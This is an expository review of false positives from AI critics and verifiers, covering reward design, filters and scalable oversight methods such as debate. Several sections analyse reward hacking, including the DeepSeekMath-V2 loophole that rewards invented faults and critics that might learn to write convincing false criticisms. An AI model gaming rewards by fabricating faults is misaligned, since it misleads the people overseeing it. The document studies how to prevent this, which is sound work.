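At a similar level of comprehensiveness, these teams made fewer false claims than the critic alone did at any setting of the search. In the terms used earlier, adding a person improved sensitivity as well as moving the threshold, whereas deleting comments at random would have removed real bugs at the same rate as false ones. The checking isn't perfect, though, as OpenAI says its trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem.

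McAleese and colleagues then tried CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique had exposed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check, where a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without critiques, only 6% received ratings that low.

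The gap suggests that critics can find serious problems that people overlook, but it probably overstates how much the critiques helped. The 24% seems to cover only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% covers answers rated flawless in general. Some contractors may also have accepted a false claim. In the other 76% of cases, the critique revealed no serious problem, so many of those reports must have been minor or wrong.

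In one experiment with a clear answer key, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed all the tests. They had 20 minutes to choose it without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help them. The team had sampled many solutions to find convincing wrong ones, and the critic couldn't spot their bugs.

### The loophole in DeepSeekMath-V2's first reward

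CriticGPT's training relied on contractors who could recognise a false claim about a short program. Recognising a false claim about a long mathematical proof takes experts and a lot of time. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a critic, which they call a verifier, that could supervise the training of a model that writes proofs. They trained a second model to check the critic's claims.

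The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives the proof a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. For the first round of training, the team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, the verifier's reward was

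1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that it kept to the required format. This formula takes no account of the faults the verifier lists. The table works through some cases.

| Expert's score | What the verifier does | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finds the real gap | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Misses the gap and invents another fault | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 1 |
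| 1 | Invents a small fault | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Invents a fatal fault | 0 | 0 |

The reward already discourages overcriticism of correct proofs, because a verifier that invents a fatal fault in one gets no reward. But on a flawed proof, the verifier gets the same reward whether it reports the real fault or an invented one. A mathematician who relied on such a verifier would learn that the proof was wrong but would look for the error in the wrong place.

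The loophole could also affect correct proofs indirectly. Suppose 80% of the training proofs are fatally flawed and the verifier can't tell whether a particular proof is right. It earns 0.8 on average if it invents a fault and scores the proof 0, but only 0.2 if it accepts the proof. So it does best to reject any proof it can't follow and make up a reason. The same holds whenever it estimates that a fatal flaw is more likely than not.

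### A second model that checks the cited faults

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. The meta-verifier mainly checks whether each cited fault exists and whether the verifier described it accurately. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it cites are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if every cited fault is real, unless it misdescribes something else or gives a score that doesn't match the faults it found.

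The verifier's new reward is the old one multiplied by this quality rating.

| Expert's score | What the verifier does | Old reward | Quality rating | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cites only the real gap, scores 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Cites the real gap and an invented fault, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Cites only an invented fault, scores 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Finds nothing wrong, scores 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
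| 1 | Finds nothing wrong, scores 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Invents a small fault, scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row shows why the verifier still needs the old reward. The meta-verifier is instructed to ignore missed faults, so an analysis that finds nothing wrong with a terrible proof can get full marks for quality. If the quality rating were the whole reward, the verifier could earn the maximum by never reporting a fault. The old reward is multiplied by the quality rating, so the verifier has to get the score right and cite real faults.

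The new reward also changes what the verifier should do when it can't follow a proof. In the example with 80% flawed proofs, inventing a fault now earns nothing if the meta-verifier always detects it, while accepting the proof still earns 0.2. If the meta-verifier misses a share u of invented faults, inventing one earns 0.8u, so accepting the proof earns more only if the meta-verifier detects more than three quarters of them.

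With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. An imperfect analysis loses half a point or a full point, so between 15% and 30% of the analyses were imperfect before the change and between 4% and 8% after it.

However, the meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, on proofs held back from training. A model trained to get higher ratings from a particular judge will usually get them, whether or not it has improved in other ways. Some of the gain could come from invented faults that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts as real. A verifier that reported fewer faults of every kind would also get a higher quality rating, though the steady accuracy of its scores makes this explanation less likely. The gain is probably real, but ratings by mathematicians would be much better evidence of its size.

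Kong and colleagues provide something closer to an independent test, because they compared verdicts with experts' labels. They first trained a proof grader with a reward for the verdict alone, and then with one that also depended on how well its reasons matched the experts' notes. The grader rejected 67% of invalid proofs with the first reward and 72% with the second. It rejected about the same share of valid proofs with both, 34.5% and 33.9%. This fits the analysis of the loophole. Rejecting a valid proof already earned nothing, so checking the reasons mainly changes how the grader handles invalid proofs.

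*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) adds the same kind of check to the training of a model that looks for faults in images.

### Labelling new proofs by majority vote

As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples to keep up. Shao and colleagues eventually stopped asking experts to label these examples. Instead, the verifier analysed each new proof several times. When an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked that analysis several times. If most of the checks confirmed the faults, the analysis counted as valid.

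For example, suppose the verifier writes eight analyses of a proof. Three of them give it a score of 0 and the other five find nothing wrong. If the rule requires two valid analyses, there are three possible outcomes:

- The checks confirm at least two of the three critical analyses, and the proof gets the label 0.
- The checks confirm none of them, and the proof gets the label 1.
- The checks confirm exactly one, and the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

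A false report now has to pass several checks before it affects training. If each check wrongly confirmed an invented fault 20% of the time, and the errors were independent, a majority of five checks would do so only 6% of the time. But the checks all come from the same model, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If that model consistently misreads some notation, most of its checks will confirm the same false fault, and the next verifier will learn the same mistake from the wrong label.

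This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but don't give a figure.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check every step of a solution 16 times and used the majority verdict on each step as its label. They labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority verdict matched their labels on 89% of these steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A critic trained on the majority labels scored 67.5 on a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks. That score combines accuracy on sound and faulty solutions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer false positives.

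Giving the labelling model the correct final answer produced a slightly worse critic, which scored 66.4. When a solution ended in a wrong answer, the labelling model tended to mark correct steps as wrong too, so an answer key can add false positives to the training data.

### Rewarding what happens after the criticism

Some developers train a critic by having another model revise its answer after reading the critique, then basing the critic's reward on the result. This avoids having to judge the critique directly, but the choice of reward matters a lot.

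*Critique-RL* (2025) compared several such rewards. One rewarded the critic for successful corrections but ignored right answers that its criticism spoiled. This taught the critic to make more aggressive suggestions, and the model revising the answers fixed more of its wrong ones but remained at greater risk of changing right ones. Two other rewards based on the revised answer protected right answers but made the critic little better at getting wrong ones fixed.

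*ReCrit* (2026) counts both. Its reward depends on how a model's answer changes after a round of criticism.

| First answer | Answer after criticism | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

These rewards make a model less likely to change its answer, though perhaps by less than expected. Suppose that changing a right answer always makes it wrong, and that changing a wrong one makes it right half the time. With a simple reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model gains on average by changing any answer that is more than 67% likely to be wrong. With *ReCrit*'s rewards, that threshold is 74%.

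### Adding sound work to the training set

The most direct way to reduce false positives is to train the critic on sound work as well as faulty work. Kong and colleagues added changes one at a time, so their results show the effect of this particularly well. The values of d′ and c (the threshold, which is lower for a harsher grader) are calculated from their published rates.

| Stage of training | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | d′ | c |
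|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 23.9% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Reward for the verdict | 67.3% | 34.5% | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 72.1% | 33.9% | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| Extra proofs, mostly invalid | 79.8% | 43.2% | 1.01 | −0.33 |
| About 1,200 valid proofs added | 77.0% | 18.6% | 1.63 | 0.08 |

The extra invalid proofs made the grader harsher but no better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. The valid proofs made it less harsh and seem to have improved its sensitivity considerably. With only 94 test proofs, each d′ could be off by several tenths, but a gain of 0.6 is probably not all chance.

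The way the team made these valid proofs may have helped. They had models repair invalid proofs by following the experts' corrections, and kept the repaired versions that strong models judged correct. The grader therefore trained on many valid proofs that closely resembled invalid ones, and it could only tell them apart by the error itself.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show what can happen without sound examples. They trained two small models to judge short Python programs. A critic could call a program correct, which always earned a fixed reward, or call it buggy and supply an input on which it fails. A bug report earned a reward only if the program failed on that input, so calling a correct program buggy never earned anything.

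Even this reward did not always prevent false positives. In one run, the team trained a critic only on buggy programs. Before this training, the critic accepted 80% of the correct programs in a separate test set, and after 30 steps it accepted none. The training included no correct programs, so the critic never lost any reward for rejecting one.

Including correct programs solved the problem only when the reward for finding a bug wasn't too large. The table gives the share of correct programs that each critic accepted. The reward ratio is the average reward for reporting a bug in a buggy program divided by the reward for calling that program correct, based on the critic's success rate before training.

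| Critic | Before training | After 100 steps, ratio of 2 | After 100 steps, ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

Each training step on a buggy program makes the critic more likely to report bugs in any program, including correct ones. Steps on correct programs have the opposite effect. When the reward for finding bugs is high enough, the buggy programs have the stronger effect and the critic reports more false bugs. When the reward is too low, the critic reports too few bugs. At a ratio of 0.95, both models nearly stopped reporting bugs because calling every program correct earned more reward. These results come mostly from single runs with small models, so the exact ratios may not apply elsewhere.

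Sound examples also have to resemble the work the critic will later see. *Cyber-JEV* (2026) describes a model trained to flag security flaws in functions from several sources. One version flagged 94.0% of 1,924 harmless functions from outside projects, apparently because it had learned to recognise where a function came from and treat that as a sign of danger. Adding patched versions of the vulnerable functions to the training set lowered the figure only to 89.9%. Also adding unchanged functions from the same files lowered it to 41.5%, which is a large improvement but still a high rate of false positives.

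Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, trained a model solely to judge faults that another model proposes in mathematical solutions. In training, every fault proposed in a valid solution counts as a false report. For an invalid solution, a model with access to the reference answer judges each proposed fault five times, and the fault counts as real if the model confirms it at least three times. The team discards faults confirmed fewer than three times, because they could be either false or merely hard to confirm.

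The table shows the share of invalid solutions the system rejected when it could wrongly reject either none or at most 5% of the valid ones. Both versions use the open model gpt-oss-120b.

| Test set | Limit on false positives | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100, university competition problems | 0% | 0.0% | 85.8% |
| | 5% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, model-written solutions | 0% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
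| | 5% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research problems | 0% | 50.4% | 57.8% |
| | 5% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The limit on false positives is the same before and after training, so a higher figure means the system got better at telling valid solutions from invalid ones, not just stricter. But Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the test solutions themselves. A threshold fixed in advance would probably produce somewhat more false positives than the limit in the table.

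The large gain on Putnam100 may come partly from the model learning to recognise the style of an official solution, much as the detector in *Cyber-JEV* learned to recognise where a function came from. The valid solutions in that set are official ones, while frontier models wrote the invalid ones, and the training data included problems from the same collection. The gain of four to seven points on the research problems, which were not used in training, is probably a better guide to how much this training helps.

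## How can false reports be filtered out before anyone acts on them?

Filters can remove most false reports before anyone reads them, but they usually remove some real faults too. In a study at Tencent, the best method removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms from a conventional bug-finding tool, along with 12% to 25% of the real bugs. Filters that run code or check a specific piece of evidence seem more trustworthy than filters that only gather more opinions, though for many kinds of work there is nothing to run or check.

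### When a report is worth showing

A reviewer doesn't have to show every fault it suspects. Trębacz and colleagues want the expected benefit of each report to outweigh its expected cost, so the value of showing one is

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Checking a report takes the developer effort whether or not the report is right. The last term covers any further harm from a false report, such as a needless change to the code.

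Suppose that catching a real bug now saves 60 minutes of work later, that checking a report takes 5 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 10. If p is the probability that the report is right, it is worth showing when

60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is above 15/70, or about 21%. The threshold depends heavily on how much a real fault would cost.

| Saving if the report is right | Lowest confidence worth showing |
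|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Never worth showing |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 21% |
| 10 hours | 2.5% |

The first row is a nitpick, which takes longer to check than it saves even if it is certainly true. A possible loss of customer data may be worth mentioning even when the critic is probably wrong. A critic that exaggerates severity, for example by calling an ordinary bug a security hole, will therefore report problems when its confidence is far too low. The formula also treats each report separately, although the tenth false alarm of the day probably damages a developer's trust more than the first.

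False reports don't waste anyone's time in training, where no person reads them, but wrong rejections still do harm, as the experiments with faulty rewards showed. Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for a grader used in training to be over-sensitive, and they treat training a reviewer for developers as a separate task.

### Do critics know how likely they are to be right?

The formula works only if the confidence figures are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the reports with a confidence of 30% are right. If a critic gives every report a confidence of 90% but only 15% are right, they all pass the 21% threshold even though none should.

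The evidence for using a model's stated confidence to filter out false reports is discouraging. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that models used as judges stated far more confidence than their accuracy justified. The most overcritical overseer in the restaurant experiment was about as confident in its wrong rejections as in its correct approvals. Results on general questions are more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a calibrated random guesser, although two did better than the human tester.

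Filtering reports by the probability the model assigns to the words of its verdict, rather than by the confidence it states, often fails too. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that these probabilities rise above 0.999 when a judge has to answer in a fixed data format, so they barely distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. In three Qwen models, the probabilities were higher for wrong verdicts. *VERDI* instead estimates confidence from the judge's written reasoning, for example by checking whether its individual steps support its final verdict. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, a right verdict got a higher score than a wrong one 66% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, where chance would be 50%. That is good enough to decide which reports to check first, but many wrong verdicts would still get high scores.

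A developer can also correct a critic's stated confidence using its past record. If only 40% of the reports it marked 90% certain turned out to be right, the developer can read "90%" as 40%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another, so a team would be safer fitting the correction on its own code.

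Severity labels are a poor substitute for confidence when filtering out false reports. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had several models review them. Reviewers from other developers labelled 70% of their correct reports as major or critical, but also 55% of their false ones. If 30 of 100 reports are correct, keeping only the major and critical ones leaves 21 correct reports and about 38 false ones. Precision rises only from 30% to about 35%, and nine correct reports are lost. Some of the "false" reports may have described real faults that nobody planted, so the labels could be a little more useful than these figures suggest.

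### Running the critic's own fix

The most direct way to check a critic's claim that a program is wrong is to run the program. Jin and Chen built a filter that does this. In their longest prompt, they asked the model for a corrected program. Whenever a model rejected a program and supplied a fix, the filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written from the task description.

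| Original program | Proposed fix | Interpretation | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The fix changed nothing that matters | Accepts the program |
| Passes | Fails | The fix broke a working program | Accepts the program |
| Fails | Passes | The program had a real fault | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | The fix or the extra tests may be wrong | Falls back on the benchmark's tests, asks the model again up to twice, and keeps the rejection if that settles nothing |

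Suppose a critic says that a function for adding up even numbers skips the last number in the list, and rewrites the loop. If both versions return 12 for the list 2, 4, 6 and agree on every other test, the filter throws out the complaint. Nobody has to interpret what the critic wrote, which helps with vague complaints about logic, the most common kind in Jin and Chen's experiments.

The next table gives averages over the five models. The averages for buggy programs are calculated from the published rates.

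| Benchmark | Correct programs rejected, before | After | Buggy programs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

On HumanEval, the filter reversed about 40 wrong rejections for each extra bug it let through. The experiment makes the filter look better than it would be in ordinary use, because the benchmark's own tests already determine whether a program is correct. Anyone who had those tests could run the program against them instead of using the critic.

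In real code review, the program has often passed the available tests before the critic reviews it, as all of Dong's defective programs had. The filter then depends on the extra tests. If GPT-4o doesn't generate an input that triggers the bug, the original and the fix behave identically and the filter discards a true report. Jin and Chen found possible evidence of this on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow and the share of accepted bugs rose most. A fairer trial would give the filter only the extra tests and keep the benchmark's tests for scoring.

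### Requiring a witness

Another way to filter out false reports is to require the critic to supply evidence. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose that a critique should count only if it comes with a witness, meaning proof of the error that a checker can verify from a short excerpt. Failing tests and counterexamples are both witnesses. If an answer claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, the critic can reply with n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. The checker needs only arithmetic to confirm this, even if it can't follow the rest of the answer.

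In this scheme, the checker has a fixed amount of effort to spend and either upholds the witness, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. A critique is valid only if the checker upholds its witness. A suitable checker never upholds a false witness, so an upheld critique shows that the answer is wrong. An answer that survives may still contain an error that no critic found.

Marro and colleagues used the scheme to rank eight models in mathematics. The models wrote questions, answered each other's questions and criticised the answers. Other models judged each critique, and people with advanced degrees spent about 90 hours settling the cases on which the judges weren't unanimous. The ranking hardly changed when a single model replaced the people, even when that model was GPT-3.5.

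This supports the idea that checking one specific claim is much easier than solving the problem. But the eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, so a judge could make many mistakes and still rank them roughly correctly. A stable ranking is weak evidence that the judges caught individual false critiques. In one published case, GPT-3.5 ruled against a critique and then explained why the critique was valid, much as GPT-4o did with correct programs.

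The scheme also lets a critic object that nobody can verify an answer within the budget because it omits steps. Overcritical graders often object to omissions, as GPT-5.5 did with valid proofs. Pointing to a missing step doesn't prove that a competent reader would need it, so someone still has to decide how much detail is enough. A critique also succeeds if the judges uphold one claim of material error, so the critic isn't penalized for including a few false claims alongside a true one. To filter individual comments, a team would have to require a witness for each.

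*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, requires the auditing model to support every issue it reports with a runnable test that fails on the code in question. An issue without such a test becomes an informational note and can't be labelled high or critical. Downgrading these issues seems wiser than deleting them, because some real faults, such as errors that depend on the exact timing of two processes, are very hard to reproduce on demand.

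A rule like this would filter out most vague complaints about logic, but it would not help with complaints that a paper lacks novelty or an essay is poorly argued. Even where tests are possible, a critic can produce one that wrongly appears to confirm its complaint. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes a month-long search for security flaws in which an agent wrote a program to demonstrate that wolfSSL, a cryptography library, leaked secret data. The program had detected its own calculation, not a leak from the library. Agarwal then added a rule that a demonstration must measure the target's behaviour.

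### Combining several readings

Without a test to run, a developer can ask for more readings. The effect depends on the rule for combining them. If one reading wrongly flags a sound item with probability f, and the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of k readings flags it is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f at 3% and eight readings, the chance that at least one reading flags a sound item is 22%. Requiring all eight to agree reduces both false positives and recall to almost zero. The table shows the results between these extremes for a critic that catches 40% of faulty items in a single reading.

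| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 40% | 3% |
| At least 1 of 8 | 98% | 22% |
| At least 2 of 8 | 89% | 2% |
| At least 4 of 8 | 41% | under 0.01% |
| All 8 | under 0.1% | practically 0% |

Repeated readings aren't independent, because a model that misreads a program once tends to misread it again. If they were independent, requiring two of eight would be far better than a single reading on both counts. At the single-reading rates in Dong's main test, eight independent readings would have flagged about 60% of the defective programs and 31% of the correct ones. The real figures were 30% and 16%. Further readings therefore add less information than independent ones would.

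Reviews by different models overlap less than repeated reviews by the same model. Song measured overlap as the share of all findings from two reviews that appeared in both. It was 52% to 62% for two sessions of the same model and 37% to 46% for sessions of different models. In one pair of reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Keeping only the reports on which both models agreed would have caught 35 errors (23%), compared with 85 (57%) if every report from either model were kept.

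These numbers cover only planted errors, so they don't show how many false reports an agreement rule would have removed. It would probably remove some kinds very well. Song attributed about 9% of the false reports from other developers' models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these were claims that a tool or feature did not exist. A model with different training data would be unlikely to make the same claim, but a second session of the same model might well repeat it. The percentages are rough because the study is small and its classification relied on keywords that nobody validated.

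Some code review systems already filter this way. The system in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) runs several reviewers, drops any comment that only one of them made, and has other models score the rest against the code. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) instead passes each comment to a second model trained to remove hallucinated ones, much like the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2. In one case, the first model flagged an unexplained number in the code that was actually part of a function's name, "WhenAwemeStartFrom2580".

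Reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. In Agarwal's project, ten agents reviewed a suspected flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and all confirmed it. The flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software responded to altered copies. Another agent, starting afresh, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The attack depended on certain responses being different, but they were identical, so there was no flaw. The reviewers had all made the same false assumption about what happens when an altered message looks valid.

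Agents also unanimously dismissed a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require at least 174 megabytes of data. Another agent, assigned to look for ways to make the flaw matter, then found that 4.8 kilobytes could trigger it, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number. Agarwal's process discarded about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws, and nobody knows how many of those discarded were real. These are one person's field notes without controlled comparisons, but the two clear failures show that a unanimous vote shouldn't settle the matter when someone could run a test.

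### Repeated checks on olympiad proofs

A strict acceptance rule can work well if a false objection does little harm. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model writes a proof and improves it, then acts as a verifier, checking the proof step by step and listing critical errors and gaps in the justification. An optional step reviews this list and deletes issues that aren't real. The model then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks.

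Suppose the verifier wrongly objects to a sound proof 10% of the time and misses the flaw in a bad proof 20% of the time, and that its errors are independent. A sound proof then passes all five checks 59% of the time, and a flawed one 0.03% of the time. A 41% chance of an unjustified rejection would infuriate a human author, but here it leads only to another round of revision, which takes only computation. The same model runs all five checks, though, so flawed proofs would probably pass much more often than 0.03% of the time.

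The system also limits the damage from false objections that survive the review. If the model disagrees with an objection, its instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage so that readers won't misunderstand it, as authors often do after a referee's mistaken comment. The proof may become clearer as a result, whereas the chemistry model described earlier gave up its correct answers.

Huang and Yang's system solved five of the six problems from 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. In a separate evaluation, the same models scored between 21% and 38% when each wrote 32 solutions and selected the one it rated best. The system also gave the models more time to reason and the chance to revise, so the improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone. Huang and Yang didn't measure the verifier's error rates, but their impression was that it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes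 reported gaps that a mathematician wouldn't consider gaps.

### Models that sort static analysis alarms

Language models can also remove false positives that other software produces. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 433 alarms from Tencent's static analysis tool. Developers and reviewers had already checked the alarms, taking 10 to 20 minutes on each, and established that 328 were false and 105 were real bugs.

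Conventional tools raise so many false alarms partly because they assume the program could take any path through the code. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program puts text from a user into a list, removes the first item and then uses the item that is now second, which is always a fixed, harmless word. The tool detects only that the user's text went into the list, so it warns that an attacker could reach the database. A language model can follow the list operations and identify the warning as false.

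Du and colleagues tried several methods with four models: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1. The ranges show the lowest and highest results among the models.

| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26–52% | 62–84% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 43–72% | 59–83% |
| LLM4SA, which supplies much more of the surrounding code | 84–96% | 65–86% |
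| LLM4PFA, which checks whether the program can reach the suspected failure | 94–98% | 75–88% |

With GPT-4o, the plain prompt removed 45% of the false alarms but also 34% of the real bugs, which is not much better than deleting alarms at random. LLM4PFA uses static analysis to find the conditions required for the reported failure, and the model then judges whether they can all hold at once. This helped far more than improving the prompt's wording.

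Whether the losses are acceptable depends on how much harm a missed bug would do. With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA removed about 308 false alarms and 13 real bugs. At 15 minutes per alarm, not checking these alarms saves 80 hours, or about six hours for each lost bug. With GPT-4o, it removed about 13 more false alarms and 13 more real bugs, which saves only half an hour for each extra bug lost. Few companies would accept that. Du and colleagues say that companies expect such a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, which LLM4PFA didn't do with any of the four models. LLM4PFA cost at most 12 cents per alarm, and they suggest using it to replace one of Tencent's two rounds of manual review.

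The models did worst on long functions with many nested conditions, where people also need the most help. The four models are old, and newer ones would probably discard fewer real bugs, but a filter that works well on one set of code can still fail on another. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested ten models on a standard set of Java programs and on alarms from seven real projects. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect filter. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.91 on the standard set but 0.37 on the real projects, where GPT-5 scored 0.96.

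Language models may also be better at filtering a conventional tool's false alarms than another language model's. The conventional tool makes mistakes because it follows fixed rules, and a model that reads the code can often see where the rules went wrong. Agarwal argues that when a language model wrote the report, the model checking it may share the bias that produced the mistake. A second model would therefore probably remove a smaller share of an AI critic's false reports than the 94% to 98% from Tencent.

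## What does an overcritical critic do to oversight that relies on model criticism?

An overcritical critic's objections are poor evidence that anything is wrong. If the critic objects to most right answers as well as most wrong ones, a judge who can't check the objections often does best to ignore them. Letting another model reply to the objections can help if the judge can follow the exchange. But in a recent direct test, critics approved wrong answers more often than they invented faults in right ones.

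### Three ways to oversee a model with critics

Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided, often by using other models. Three of these methods rely on criticism, and a false criticism enters each at a different point.

In the simplest form of oversight that relies on model criticism, a critic lists possible faults in an answer, and a person or a weaker model reads the list before judging the answer. The idea is that confirming a fault someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this with human judges. In this setup, a false criticism reaches the judge without a rebuttal.

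*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a setup in which models can reply to criticism. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's false criticisms.

Recursive schemes use critics to supervise other critics. When a criticism is too hard to judge, a second critic looks for faults in it, and a third could check the second. Saunders and colleagues suggest training such "critiquers of critiquers", and the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 does a similar job. A false criticism can enter at any level. The first critic may invent a fault in an answer, or the second may invent a fault in a correct criticism, causing the judge to dismiss it.

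### What an objection is worth

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and the critic objects to 19 of them (95%). If it also objects to 10% of the 80 right answers, it makes 27 objections, 19 of them justified. An answer it objects to then has a 70% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for answers overall. If the critic instead objects to 60% of the right answers, it makes 67 objections, with the same 19 justified, and the chance is only 28%.

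| Right answers it objects to | Chance of error after an objection | Chance of error without one | Answers it approves, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1.4% | 73 |
| 30% | 44% | 1.8% | 57 |
| 60% | 28% | 3.0% | 33 |
| 95% | 20% | 20% | 5 |

As the false positive rate rises, the critic's approvals stay informative for much longer than its objections do. Even at a 60% false positive rate, only 3% of the answers it approves are wrong, so a judge could accept those answers, which make up a third of the total, and examine the rest. But scalable oversight is meant for judges who often can't examine the rest, and this approach doesn't help them.

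A judge who can't check anything has to either follow the critic or ignore it. Following the critic in the first row leads to the right decision on 91 of the 100 answers. Following the critic in the third row leads to the right decision on only 51, while ignoring it and accepting every answer gets 80 right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the judge should ignore the third-row critic, so that critic contributes nothing to the decision.

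These figures are based only on whether a critic objects. Real critics also give reasons, so a judge who can check even some of those reasons can recover part of the lost information.

### Does a critic's help mislead people?

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to summarise particular aspects of stories and articles, and to criticise such summaries. The model had to produce a criticism even when a summary was perfect. Separate scores estimated whether the summary had a flaw and whether the criticism was helpful. In the experiment, people wrote criticisms of summaries, either unaided or while shown up to eight of the model's criticisms, ranked by the helpfulness score.

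When people worked alone, they found fault with 54% of the model-written summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With the critic's help, they found fault with 78%, and the average rating was 4.9. The critiques may have helped people notice real flaws they had missed, or led them to see flaws that weren't there.

The team tested this on summaries that people had written with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. People found the flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. The writers of the summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, barely below the 73% for those made without it. But people made more criticisms overall when they had help, so the number of invalid ones rose, by calculation, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

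All these summaries were flawed, so the check can't show how often the critic led people to find fault with a sound one. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading criticism of a good answer may look just like a good criticism of a poor one. Their critic was trained only to imitate people and was never rewarded for convincing anyone, but a critic trained on judges' verdicts might learn to write false criticisms that are harder to spot. CriticGPT's training, described earlier, tried to prevent this by having contractors mark down false claims.

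### How debate answers a false objection

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects to Bali because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. A judge who heard only that objection would choose Alaska, but the second model replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks.

The debate proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that's true, a model that invents faults will lose debates, and training will teach it to stop. The rules also don't require either model to attack a sound answer, since both are allowed to give the same one.

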